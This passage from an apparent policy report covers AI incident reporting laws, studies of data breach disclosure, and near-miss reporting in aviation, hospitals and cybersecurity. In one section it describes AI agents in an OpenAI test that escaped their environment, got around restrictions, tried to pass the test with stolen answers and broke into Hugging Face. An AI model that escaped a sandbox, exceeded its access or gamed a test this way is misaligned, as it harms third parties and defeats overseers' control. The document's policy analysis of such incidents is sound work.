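| GDPR | Breach of personal data | Privacy regulator; people at high risk | 72 hours to the regulator | No general duty to tell the public | No |
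| SEC rule | Cybersecurity incident material to investors | Investors | Four business days after a finding of materiality | Public | Only if material, so rarely |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Confidential, with anonymised yearly report | Only some deception by models |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Confidential, with anonymised yearly report | Same as California |
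| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same as California | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly report | Same as California |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm from a high-risk AI system | National authorities | 2, 10 or 15 days | Authorities only | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident, including stolen weights | European AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Authorities only | No separate duty |

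### Testing the state laws on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within days, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the state laws arguably would not have required OpenAI to report the incident.

The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it did not fit the three kinds of incident that require harm. The remaining kind was deception by a model, for which Arnold and Llerena tested three elements.

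Arnold and Llerena left open the first element, whether the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. The agents had got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers, which looks like deception, but they may just have been using every available means to solve the task. The public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

The second element is whether the behaviour happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The agents were in an evaluation designed to elicit hacking skills, but only on set tasks in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, nobody had planned for an attack on a real company, and they thought this element was arguably met.

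The third condition is that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, which they considered the hardest to satisfy. Agents that can hack on their own are more dangerous than agents that cannot, but most improvements in AI make models more dangerous in some way. A break-in with limited losses falls far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar damage in the definition.

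All three elements must be present, so doubt about any of them gives a company a reason not to report. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the test is circular. Officials need details of an incident to judge whether it involved deception or increased a risk, but the company has to decide those questions before it must give officials any details. New York's "reasonable belief" standard helps a little because a company need not be certain, but it must still reasonably believe that every element is present.

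New York's first version would have fit the case better. It covered both a model acting on its own without a user's request and the critical failure of a control, and either description seems to fit. Neither required proof of deception. OpenAI could still have argued that the break-in was not demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, a requirement close to the third element in the present laws.

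Arnold and Llerena proposed that the duty to report should depend on what officials or the public could learn from an incident. Reportable incidents would include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Stolen models and loss of control would have to be reported even if no one was injured. They also proposed letting agencies adjust the list by regulation, since an event that is surprising now may be well understood in two years.

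Arnold and Llerena also want reports to contain more. OpenAI chose to publish a summary of the break-in, but if a state law had applied, it would have required little more than a date and a short description. Officials would not necessarily have learned how secure the test environment was, how the company detected the escape, how long it took to warn the victim, or whether similar things had happened before. Arnold and Llerena would give agencies investigative powers so that officials could ask about these details.

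### The case for narrow triggers

The most practical argument for a narrow law is that companies must be able to tell when it applies. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that New York's first bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Arnold and Llerena's proposal is open to the same objection. An engineer who sees a model behave oddly cannot easily know whether officials would find the behavior unexpected, and a company that faces a fine for guessing wrong will either report everything or hire lawyers to defend its decision not to report. Regulations could clarify the duty, but an agency would have to write them first.

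Narrow bills have also been easier to pass. California's governor vetoed a broader AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described its successor, SB 53, as much narrower and "very light-touch". If SB 53 had included a wider reporting duty, it might have failed too, leaving no reporting law at all.

A wide trigger could also produce many trivial reports. Sidhu and colleagues describe automated monitors that already generate so many alerts that checking them significantly burdens developers' own staff. If companies reported every doubtful case to be safe, a small state office could miss a serious one. The law would then fail to meet Laube and Böhme's condition for being useful, which is that the authority turns reports into useful warnings.

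Reports could also leak secrets, particularly before the company has fixed the flaw that let an intruder in. California and New York have addressed much of this concern by keeping reports confidential, which also makes the laws easier to enforce. If publicity would make a report cost a company $9 million and the fine for concealment were $1 million, the authority would have to audit 90% of companies that report nothing, according to Laube and Böhme's formula. If confidentiality cut the cost of reporting to $100,000, it would need to audit only about 9%. The drawback is that the public learns nothing about individual companies.

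Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty triggered by a risk assessment may also give a company a reason to do a weaker assessment or skip it. They would set minimum standards for assessments, let companies combine and anonymise some reports, and allow periodic reports for events that need no urgent response. If reporting quickly would interfere with stopping an attack, the company could send a brief notice first and the details later.

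These are good reasons for a law to cover few kinds of incident, but they do not justify waiting for an injury before a developer has to report stolen weights. Unauthorised copying of a frontier model's weights is a specific event, so a company can decide whether to report it without predicting a catastrophe, even if it is unsure how much an intruder took. Such thefts should also be too rare to overwhelm the office that receives the reports, and the reports can stay confidential. Companies that have signed the EU's Code would have little extra work, because they have already committed to reporting such a theft to the AI Office within five days and could send much the same information to California.

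The argument about a flood of reports is stronger against a duty to report every near miss or every surprising act by a model. A lawmaker writing such a duty would have little experience to guide the choice of threshold and would probably need to change it later.

### Proposals in autumn 2026

Several governments considered new reporting duties after the summer's incidents. None of the American proposals described here would clearly close the gap in reporting requirements for stolen model weights.

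The Washington State attorney general's office recommended in November that organisations using AI be required to tell residents if an AI agent gains unauthorised access to their personal information, as Riley (2026) reported for Law360. This would remove any doubt that an intrusion by software counts. The requirement would still apply only to personal data, so it would not cover the theft of model weights or an agent that broke into a company and read only its source code.

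A bill in Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Merken and Scarcella quote its sponsor calling it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Such a law could require companies to report another incident like the one at Hugging Face without proof of harm, but it would not clearly cover a person stealing a copy of a model. Another proposal would let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking precautions against harm. A federal reporting law could replace state laws in practice, because California and New York may let developers comply with a federal rule instead if it is at least as strict as their own.

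SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and annually after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to take up the injury condition separately.

Australia has gone furthest. On November 10, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed an OpenAI agent's break-in at a government medical statistics portal. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, he said they included mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and a new regulator able to impose significant penalties. The recommendation's wording on reporting is weaker. As quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia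 to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), it is for the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting".

The Australian government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. It has not decided how soon companies would have to report incidents. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties, which could make them more willing to report incidents that reflect badly on them. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone.

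## Statistical studies: what happens when companies disclose breaches

The state laws on frontier AI are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. The first of the laws on personal data took effect in 2003, and researchers have used these laws to study whether disclosure reduces harm, how much companies withhold and what disclosure costs them. In a smaller group of studies, researchers have examined whether outsiders can predict which organisations will suffer a breach.

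### Whether disclosure laws reduce harm

American states adopted breach notification laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with those that did not yet have one. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) makes this comparison using identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. It estimates that a law reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average.

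That figure is uncertain. A working version of the paper put the fall at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. A 2008 version found no statistically significant effect. Shostack + Friends' *Please read more carefully* (2008) noted this while criticising a trade publication for reporting that the laws do not work. A study with too little data can miss a real effect, and the later versions covered more years.

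The estimate also looks large, given how the laws are supposed to work. Romanosky and colleagues attribute at most 35% of identity thefts with a known cause to corporate breaches, so the laws would have had to prevent about 17% of the thefts caused by breaches to reduce the total by 6.1%. Yet they also report that after a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up free credit monitoring. Better security at companies could explain the rest of the reduction, but the study did not measure security. Complaints are an imperfect measure of identity theft, since many victims never complain and publicity about a new law may prompt more of them to do so. The researchers checked for the effect of publicity by counting newspaper articles that mentioned identity theft, and their result held.

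Some researchers chose not to count breaches because a disclosure law makes more breaches public even if no more of them happen. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023) counted them in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, using a non-profit organisation's list of breaches from 2005 to 2019. They found no significant change in the number or size of breaches after states adopted laws. This is weaker evidence against the laws than it seems. If a law cut breaches from 100 to 80 but raised the share that became public from 40% to 50%, the list would show 40 breaches both before and after. Vaaler and Greenwood also looked at identity theft, which does not have this problem, and found a fall from 2005 to 2010 but none over the whole period.

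*Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion about breaches. It compared individual companies instead of states and found that they had significantly fewer breaches once a disclosure law applied to them. They were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls. A disclosure law should increase the number of known breaches, so a fall is harder to dismiss than no change. The main doubt is whether some companies disclosed fewer breaches because they stopped looking for them.

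State laws also differ in their details, and *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) estimated the effect of each provision on identity theft complaints over about 20 years. It compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted average of states without it, choosing the weights so that the average matched the state's complaint rates before adoption.

| Provision | Change in complaints |
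|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.55% |
| Duty extends to encrypted data | −11.46% |
| Company must also notify a state regulator | −9.58% |
| Fixed deadline for notifying people | −9.32% |
| Company must also notify credit reporting agencies | −7.71% |
| Consumers can sue | −3.40% |
| No exemption for breaches the company considers harmless | +4.91% |

The rise in the last row might mean that people who receive too many notices ignore the important ones, but the study did not test this. The estimates for single provisions are uncertain because there are few years of data from before the laws and the effects vary widely between states. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) used a different method on a shorter period. Its results for encryption rules, deadlines and the exemption for harmless breaches were the opposite of Kesari's, as Kesari acknowledges.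 Both studies found fewer complaints where companies had to tell a regulator, so this is the best supported of the detailed findings. Neither study shows whether this is because regulators help victims directly or because companies improve their security for fear of regulators.

### How much companies withhold

Nobody can count the breaches that companies successfully hide, so Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, instead studied attacks that companies kept quiet about until an outsider discovered them. They sampled 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies from 2010 to 2015. Companies disclosed 143 of the attacks promptly and withheld 47, meaning they had known for at least two days when the news came out another way. They treated the other 86 as immaterial.

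Excluding the immaterial attacks, companies withheld 47 of 190, or about a quarter. The true share is probably higher, since the sample includes a withheld attack only if somebody found it.

Share prices fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company disclosed an attack, and by 3.56% in the month after an outsider revealed one the company had withheld. The authors conclude that companies hide the more severe attacks. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment, although the result held after a statistical adjustment for this. Withheld attacks averaged 4.92 on a separate ten-point severity index and disclosed ones 4.32, a small difference that could be due to chance.

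The study also estimates how suspicious investors must be before a company discloses. It uses Dye's model, in which investors mark down a silent company according to how likely they think it is to be hiding something. A company discloses an attack only if the damage is smaller than that markdown. The calculation runs as follows:

1. If the damage from disclosed attacks is spread evenly between zero and the largest loss a company would disclose, that largest loss is twice the average, or 2 × 0.72% = 1.44%.
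2. The average damage from a hidden attack is taken to be 3.56%.
3. The markdown for silence is the probability of a hidden attack multiplied by 3.56%. It equals 1.44% when the probability is 1.44 / 3.56, or about 40%.

Companies therefore seem to disclose when investors already see about a 40% chance of a hidden attack. This figure does not measure what share of attacks companies hide. The estimate assumes that the 47 withheld attacks that later became public resemble those that never did.

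The companies that withheld news of attacks faced less scrutiny. An average of 10 stock analysts followed them, compared with 14 for the companies that disclosed, and their corporate governance was weaker. In later work, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers traded their company's shares while withholding news of an attack. They were less likely to do this where state law clearly required them to report the attack than where they could use their own judgement.

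The 2018 study also mentions a larger but less informative gap. Listed companies disclosed about 300 attacks over the period, while the telecoms company Verizon put the number of breaches in the American private sector above 20,000. Most companies in the private sector are not listed, so the ratio of the two numbers is not a disclosure rate.

Surveys of security staff suggest that pressure to keep quiet is common. Bitdefender (2025) reported that 57.6% of more than 1,200 IT and security professionals in six countries had been told to keep a breach confidential when they believed the authorities should know. Singapore had the highest share, at 75.7%. The overall share was 38% higher than in Bitdefender's 2023 report, which implies about 42% then. Bitdefender sells security software and published the survey as marketing, though the market research firm Censuswide carried it out.

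The survey counts people rather than breaches, so one hidden breach at a large company could account for a dozen of the answers. A person who received such an instruction once in a long career also counts the same as someone who receives it every month. Some respondents may have been wrong about what the law required, or have worked for a company that reported the breach later. The result makes it hard to believe that concealment is rare, but it doesn't show what share of breaches companies disclose, which an outsider needs to know to interpret a company's lack of disclosures.

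### What disclosure costs

Most evidence on cost comes from event studies, which measure how a company's share price moves around an announcement, usually relative to the market. The fall is typically small. An early study that Romanosky and colleagues review found that share prices fell 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach, and that the effect soon faded. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* also found a short-lived fall after a company's first publicly known hack, although the hack affected company policies for up to five years. Woods and Böhme reviewed such research and concluded that the market's reactions were becoming less damaging over time.

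These averages come mostly from breaches that companies chose to disclose. If companies hide the worst ones, as Amir and colleagues found, the averages understate what a severe breach would cost. The averages also combine the cost of disclosure with the cost of the breach itself. A company that pays for repairs and loses business secrets is worth less even if nobody outside hears about the breach, so the fall in share price isn't only a penalty for disclosing it.

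The SEC's rule, in force since December 2023, obliges listed companies to disclose material incidents, which should have given researchers a less selective sample. Companies disclose them under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for important company news. The law firm Debevoise (2025) counted only 26 companies that had used Item 1.05 by February 2025. In many of the early filings, companies said that the incident had not had a material effect, which suggests that they were disclosing to be safe.

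In May 2024 the SEC told companies to reserve Item 1.05, the mandatory heading, for material incidents, and many began reporting other incidents under Item 8.01, a general heading for voluntary disclosures. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) counted 41 companies that had disclosed incidents since April 2024, 26 under Item 8.01 and 15 under Item 1.05. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026), which classified filings by their content, found that about two thirds of those that reported cybersecurity incidents since the rule began did not use Item 1.05. A search for Item 1.05 alone would miss most of these disclosures.

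The filings also provide little to analyse. Bloomberg Law's *2024's SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) found that companies made far fewer filings than expected in the first year, and that they filed quickly but gave the bare minimum of detail.

Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, measured share prices from the day before an Item 1.05 filing to five trading days after it. Prices fell on average, with larger falls at smaller companies. These were raw price changes, so they include any movement in the wider market. Canary Research's *Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* (2026), a brief from a single analyst, gives Block's figure for small companies as 7.49% and reports that it shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.41% across 3,290 events. Companies have made far fewer than 3,290 Item 1.05 filings, so the larger sample must include many events of other kinds.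 Neither figure is a reliable guide to what a material breach costs, because the first is based on few companies and the second on a looser definition.

Companies may also fear losing customers. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examined the 2014 breach at the American retailer Home Depot, in which thieves took 56 million card numbers. Home Depot apparently did not know about the theft until a journalist reported it. The researchers used one bank's debit card records for 302 stores over 20 weeks. They reasoned that angry customers could switch most easily if a Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, was nearby, so they compared the 188 stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with the other 114. They found no sign that the stores near a Lowe's lost sales.

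The study's sales estimate is consistent with a change of about 18% in either direction. Its estimate of customer visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. This is evidence against a mass boycott but not against a modest loss of business. The study also concerns a hardware shop, and a bank that sends confidential documents to an AI developer may care more about a breach than the shop's customers would.

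### Whether outsiders can predict breaches

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tried to forecast breaches from 258 measurements that anyone could make from outside an organisation. These covered signs of poor management, such as badly configured servers, and signs of existing trouble, such as spam coming from the organisation's network. The researchers trained a program on these measurements and more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents. It flagged about 90% of the organisations that went on to have an incident and about 10% of those that did not.

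Even with that accuracy, most warnings could be false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 organisations will have a reported breach next year. The program would flag 45 of them, along with 95 of the other 950, so only about a third of the flagged organisations would have a reported breach. The warnings could still help an insurer with thousands of customers, but one warning is weak grounds for condemning a company.

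The program was also trained on reported incidents, so an organisation that hid a breach, or never noticed it, would count as one whose defences had worked. Two of the researchers held positions at QuadMetrics, which had a commercial interest in this kind of forecast.

The evidence that past breaches predict future ones is thinner. Of the 156 companies that Amir and colleagues studied, 58 suffered more than one attack, and those 58 accounted for 178 of the 276 attacks. This concentration does not establish that those companies had poor security, because they may have been bigger, richer or more closely watched.

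The same problem affects studies of security spending. If a researcher ignores how much each company has that is worth stealing, spending on defence can appear to cause breaches, because companies with more to protect spend more and are breached more often. Statisticians call this confounding, and it is one source of the spurious results that Woods and Böhme warned about.

In the invented figures below, a security team halves the risk of a breach at both banks and bakeries, but banks face ten times the risk and are more likely to have a team.

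| | Companies with a security team | Breaches among them | Companies without one | Breaches among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 800 | 160 (20%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Bakeries | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| All companies | 1,000 | 164 (16.4%) | 1,000 | 112 (11.2%) |

Comparing banks with banks and bakeries with bakeries shows the real effect of security teams. The bottom row alone wrongly suggests that they make breaches more likely. Comparing similar companies is harder in real data, because nobody has a direct measure of how much a company attracts attackers.

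The Kansas City Fed pointed out that organisations with weak security may not notice that a breach has occurred. A company that improves its monitoring may therefore also appear to become less secure, because it detects more breaches.

Either effect could explain a surprising result from earlier work reviewed by Hydari and colleagues. One study found that higher spending on IT security was associated with fewer breaches at companies that used little digital technology but more breaches at highly digital ones. The researchers suggested that skilled hackers treat heavy spending as a sign that a company has something worth stealing. It is at least as plausible that companies with more to steal both spend more and attract more attacks, or that the spending paid for tools that found more breaches.

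An outsider using past breaches as evidence should therefore compare companies with similar assets and attackers, and adjust for how hard each one looks for intruders, because a raw count does not account for these differences.

### How far the findings apply to AI developers

Most of these studies concern personal data, and many of the companies in them are publicly traded. The benefits they measured depend partly on victims being able to act, for example by cancelling a stolen card, and there is no equivalent way to cancel a stolen model. The finding on regulators may apply better to model theft, since an official who learns of a theft can investigate it and warn other developers. But that finding is based on identity theft complaints, and there is no comparable count of the harm from stolen models.

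Breaches that AI developers withhold may also stay hidden longer. Many of the withheld attacks in the 2018 study came out because customers noticed fraud or hackers published what they had taken. A government that steals model weights or training methods has strong reasons to keep the theft secret. Dye's model implies that developers could then more easily withhold it, because investors and customers would have less reason to suspect it. Journalists and analysts watch the leading developers closely, which could bring breaches to light sooner, but they are better placed to hear from unhappy employees than to detect a foreign intelligence service.

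Forecasting breaches at AI developers from outside would also be harder. A badly configured server may give an ordinary criminal a way in, but it is weak evidence of whether a developer can stop a state that recruits one of its engineers. There are also too few developers to train a program on. The Frontier Model Forum's six members would supply 30 yearly records in five years, compared with the 1,000 incidents that Liu and colleagues used.

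Researchers could learn more if they could read individual incident reports. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) notes that American breach reports have inspired numerous studies, and that authorities have many options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. If California, New York and Illinois gave approved researchers confidential access to the reports behind their yearly summaries, the researchers could compare developers without exposing anyone's defences to attackers.

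## Evidence on near misses: aviation, hospitals, experiments and cybersecurity

Researchers studying breaches at AI developers have very few known cases. Near misses could give them more to study, because an attacker usually has to get past several safeguards to steal anything important, and most attempts should fail at one of them.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year on a company with three safeguards, each of which stops 90% of the attempts that reach it (these numbers are invented). About 100 attempts get past the first safeguard, ten get past the second, and one gets past all three and causes a loss. Now suppose the second safeguard deteriorates and stops only 80%. The company will average two losses a year instead of one, and 20 attempts will reach the last safeguard instead of ten.

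If the company counts only losses, it will probably not notice the change. With an average of one loss a year, it would have two or more in about 26% of years by chance. But if an average of ten attempts a year reach the last safeguard, it would see 20 or more in only about 0.3% of years. These figures assume that attempts are independent and that the company notices all of them.

Near misses also show which safeguards work. After its 2014 breach, Home Depot said that the thieves had used a supplier's password and then gained wider access. Bellovin points out in *A Cyber NTSB* that the company did not say which parts of the network the thieves failed to reach, or why. Other companies could have learned from the defences that worked.

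Companies should also find near misses easier to talk about. *Tensions persist, including security, transparency, and blame*, from the report of a workshop on investigating cyber incidents, notes that a lawsuit is less likely when a safeguard worked and that the company has a positive story to tell. Investors may even respond favourably. A 2025 study by Schuetz and colleagues, described in *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026), found that share prices were higher after near misses with ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) than when there had been no attack. However, companies probably publicise the near misses that flatter them, so investors might react differently to one that exposed poor security.

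### How the aviation system works

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

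The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 to fill this gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can voluntarily report anything they consider unsafe. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, but NASA runs it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised people would not trust a system run by the agency that punishes them.

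Reports are confidential, but they initially include the reporter's name. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter for more detail. NASA then returns the part of the form with the name on it, removes identifying details from the rest and destroys the original. After that, NASA no longer has the name, so a court cannot order NASA to hand it over.

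In return, the FAA gives reporters limited immunity. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The violation was accidental.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
4. The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

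By April 2026 the system had received more than 2.3 million reports, and it now generally receives over 10,000 a month. NASA had used them to issue more than 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It also publishes a monthly newsletter and a searchable database of reports with names removed. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, puts the cost of processing at about $3 million a year. NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports that year, or roughly $24 per report.

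NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. After an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to repaint and enlarge an X on the pavement and move it closer to the runway edge. Most of the system's results are similarly modest, though NASA says its reports also contributed to larger changes, including a 1981 rule against distracting pilots during critical stages of a flight.

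It is hard to establish how many lives near-miss reports have saved in American aviation, and NASA acknowledges that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable. American aviation also has thorough crash investigations and mandatory changes to aircraft design, so the fall in deaths since the 1970s cannot be credited to the reports alone.

### Whether more reports mean more safety

The number of reports alone is weak evidence about safety. The ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019, 65,656 in 2020 and 106,087 in 2023. The 2020 drop came when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, so it is not evidence that flying became safer. NASA described the later rise as a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. *Airline Close Calls*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, quotes a New York Times investigation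 which found that near misses in the database had more than doubled in a decade. The Times could not tell whether flying had become more dangerous or people had become more willing to report.

A fall in reports is just as ambiguous. When reports to a separate programme for charter operators fell in 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation suggested that safety might have improved, but warned that employees might be taking part less (AIN, 2025).

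Researchers can do better by comparing reports with an outcome that is hard to hide, such as deaths. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Barnett and Wang, 2000) measured an airline's safety by the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would die. On American domestic jets, someone who took one flight a day would fly for an average of about 19,000 years before dying in a crash.

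Barnett (2019) compared this risk with the rates of less serious events at major American airlines from January 1990 to March 1996. A correlation of +1 means the two rise together perfectly, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls as the other rises.

| Events counted | Correlation with passenger death risk |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Accidents and incidents | −0.21 |
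| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

All four correlations were negative, whereas they would be strongly positive if incidents were a good warning of fatal crashes. Leaving out minor events made the measure worse. From the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, accidents and incidents per 100,000 domestic flights doubled, while the risk of death per flight fell by two thirds.

In these figures, incident rates failed to identify the dangerous airlines, but the figures do not show that incidents make airlines safer. The country had only about ten major airlines, and with ten, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to be unlikely to arise by chance. Fatal crashes are also so rare that a single one can greatly change an airline's record.

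Edmondson (1996) found that hospital units whose nurses rated their managers and colleagues more highly had more recorded drug errors. She had expected better-run units to have fewer errors. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* covered eight units at two American hospitals. Investigators looked for errors by reviewing patients' charts and asking staff, and the rates they recorded differed about tenfold between units.

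The likely explanation was that staff in those units were more willing to talk about mistakes. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, observed the units and ranked them by how open they were. The ranking closely matched the rates of recorded errors. The study shows how a well-run team can have a higher recorded error rate, but eight units are too few for a precise estimate, and the study did not establish that the open units harmed fewer patients.

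*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) analysed 5,879,954 incident reports from English acute hospitals, covering about ten years. In 70.3% of them the patient came to no harm, and in 0.9% the reporter judged that the incident had caused severe harm or death. That is 78 harmless incidents for each severe one, although "no harm" includes errors that reached a patient as well as errors that staff caught in time.

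Hospitals that reported more incidents did not have significantly different death rates. They faced fewer legal claims per bed, which fits Edmondson's explanation, since open hospitals may deal with complaints better. Reporting was also higher where staff believed that reports were confidential and that managers gave feedback, but these correlations were weak (0.17 to 0.26).

The hospital studies therefore conflict on whether a high count is a good sign. Edmondson found that high counts went with better teamwork, while Howell and colleagues found no connection between counts and deaths. The studies measured different things, and a hospital's death rate depends heavily on how ill its patients are, so Howell's larger study could have missed a real benefit. Neither study supports the common assumption that a company with more reported near misses is less safe, but it would be equally wrong to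 rank AI developers with the highest count first. Readers learn more from what the reports contain, such as how often an attack reached the last safeguard and whether the company fixed the safeguards that had failed.

### How people misread near misses

A report helps only if its readers see the danger. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested whether people do. Participants read about a spacecraft project manager who made questionable decisions. The decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or succeeded only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and much more highly than the one whose mission failed.

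In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Everyone had the same figures for the chance of damage, but those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to take the risk, treating good luck as evidence of safety.

The way a near miss is described can reverse this effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held in scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling, and among people with different levels of experience with the hazard.

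None of these experiments used breach reports, but they suggest how to write one. Suppose a developer writes, "We blocked an attempted intrusion and no data was lost." Most readers will conclude that its security is good. It could instead write, "An attacker used a stolen key to get past two of the three controls around our model weights. The third, which we had switched on a week earlier, stopped the attack." Both statements could describe the same event, but engineers can learn what to fix only from the second. A report should therefore describe which safeguards failed, which one held, and what would have happened without it.

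### Near misses in cybersecurity

In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds's network management software, which gave them a way into the company's customers. The security company Palo Alto Networks was one target, but its own product detected suspicious behaviour and stopped the intrusion. Palo Alto Networks traced the problem to its SolarWinds server and later wrote a blog post about its success. *Tensions persist* reports that the company had not investigated deeply enough to discover how the attackers got in, and so did not find the wider campaign.

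The workshop report argues that a deeper investigation or wider sharing could have exposed the campaign sooner. Nobody can be sure, because one strange server might have looked like a local problem. But if three companies had reported strange behaviour from a SolarWinds server to the same body, an analyst would have had good reason to examine the software itself. Before the TWA crash, too, one organisation had survived a danger and others had not learned of it.

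Bair, Bellovin and colleagues (2018) proposed a Cyber Safety Reporting System, modeled on the ASRS, in *That Was Close! Reward Reporting of Cybersecurity "Near Misses"*. Companies would voluntarily report attacks and near misses to a neutral body, which would build a database for researchers and industry. They give the example of a near miss in which a user clicks a link in a fraudulent email after the fake site has gone offline.

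The draft version of *That Was Close! Reward Reporting of Cybersecurity 'Near Misses'* (2017) also considers compulsory reporting. It says this would produce better data and make companies bear more of the costs that their poor security imposes on others, but would be hard to implement and might cost more than it was worth.

Much of the proposal concerns liability, since regulators could fine a company for a weakness it reports and customers could sue. In his slides, Bellovin suggests that regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission should agree not to penalise companies for what they report voluntarily, and that state attorneys general would have to agree too. He leaves open the question of civil lawsuits, which a regulator's promise would not prevent.

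This is partly why the proposal focuses on near misses. *Voluntary Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2017), by one of the proposal's authors, explains that if the company fended off the attack, there may be no victims with a claim. Shostack and Bellovin (2018) asked a US government agency to bring companies and regulators together to define a near miss, clarify which reports regulators would disregard, and run trials of data collection.

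The definition of a near miss in cybersecurity is still unsettled. The EU's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, defines it broadly as an event that could have compromised data or services but did not. Van Steen and colleagues divide near misses into four types, according to whether a person or a system prevented the harm and whether it was prevented through action or inaction.

| | Prevented harm by acting | Prevented harm by not acting |
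|---|---|---|
| Person | A bank employee queries a misspelt word in a fraudulent payment order | An employee believes a fraudulent email but is too busy to answer it |
| System | Monitoring software detects an unauthorised device on a factory's network | Malicious software fails because the victim has not installed the update it was written for |

Some of the entries in the right-hand column reflect luck, which a company should not mistake for good security. An old, unpatched program that happens to block one attack will probably fail to block the next.

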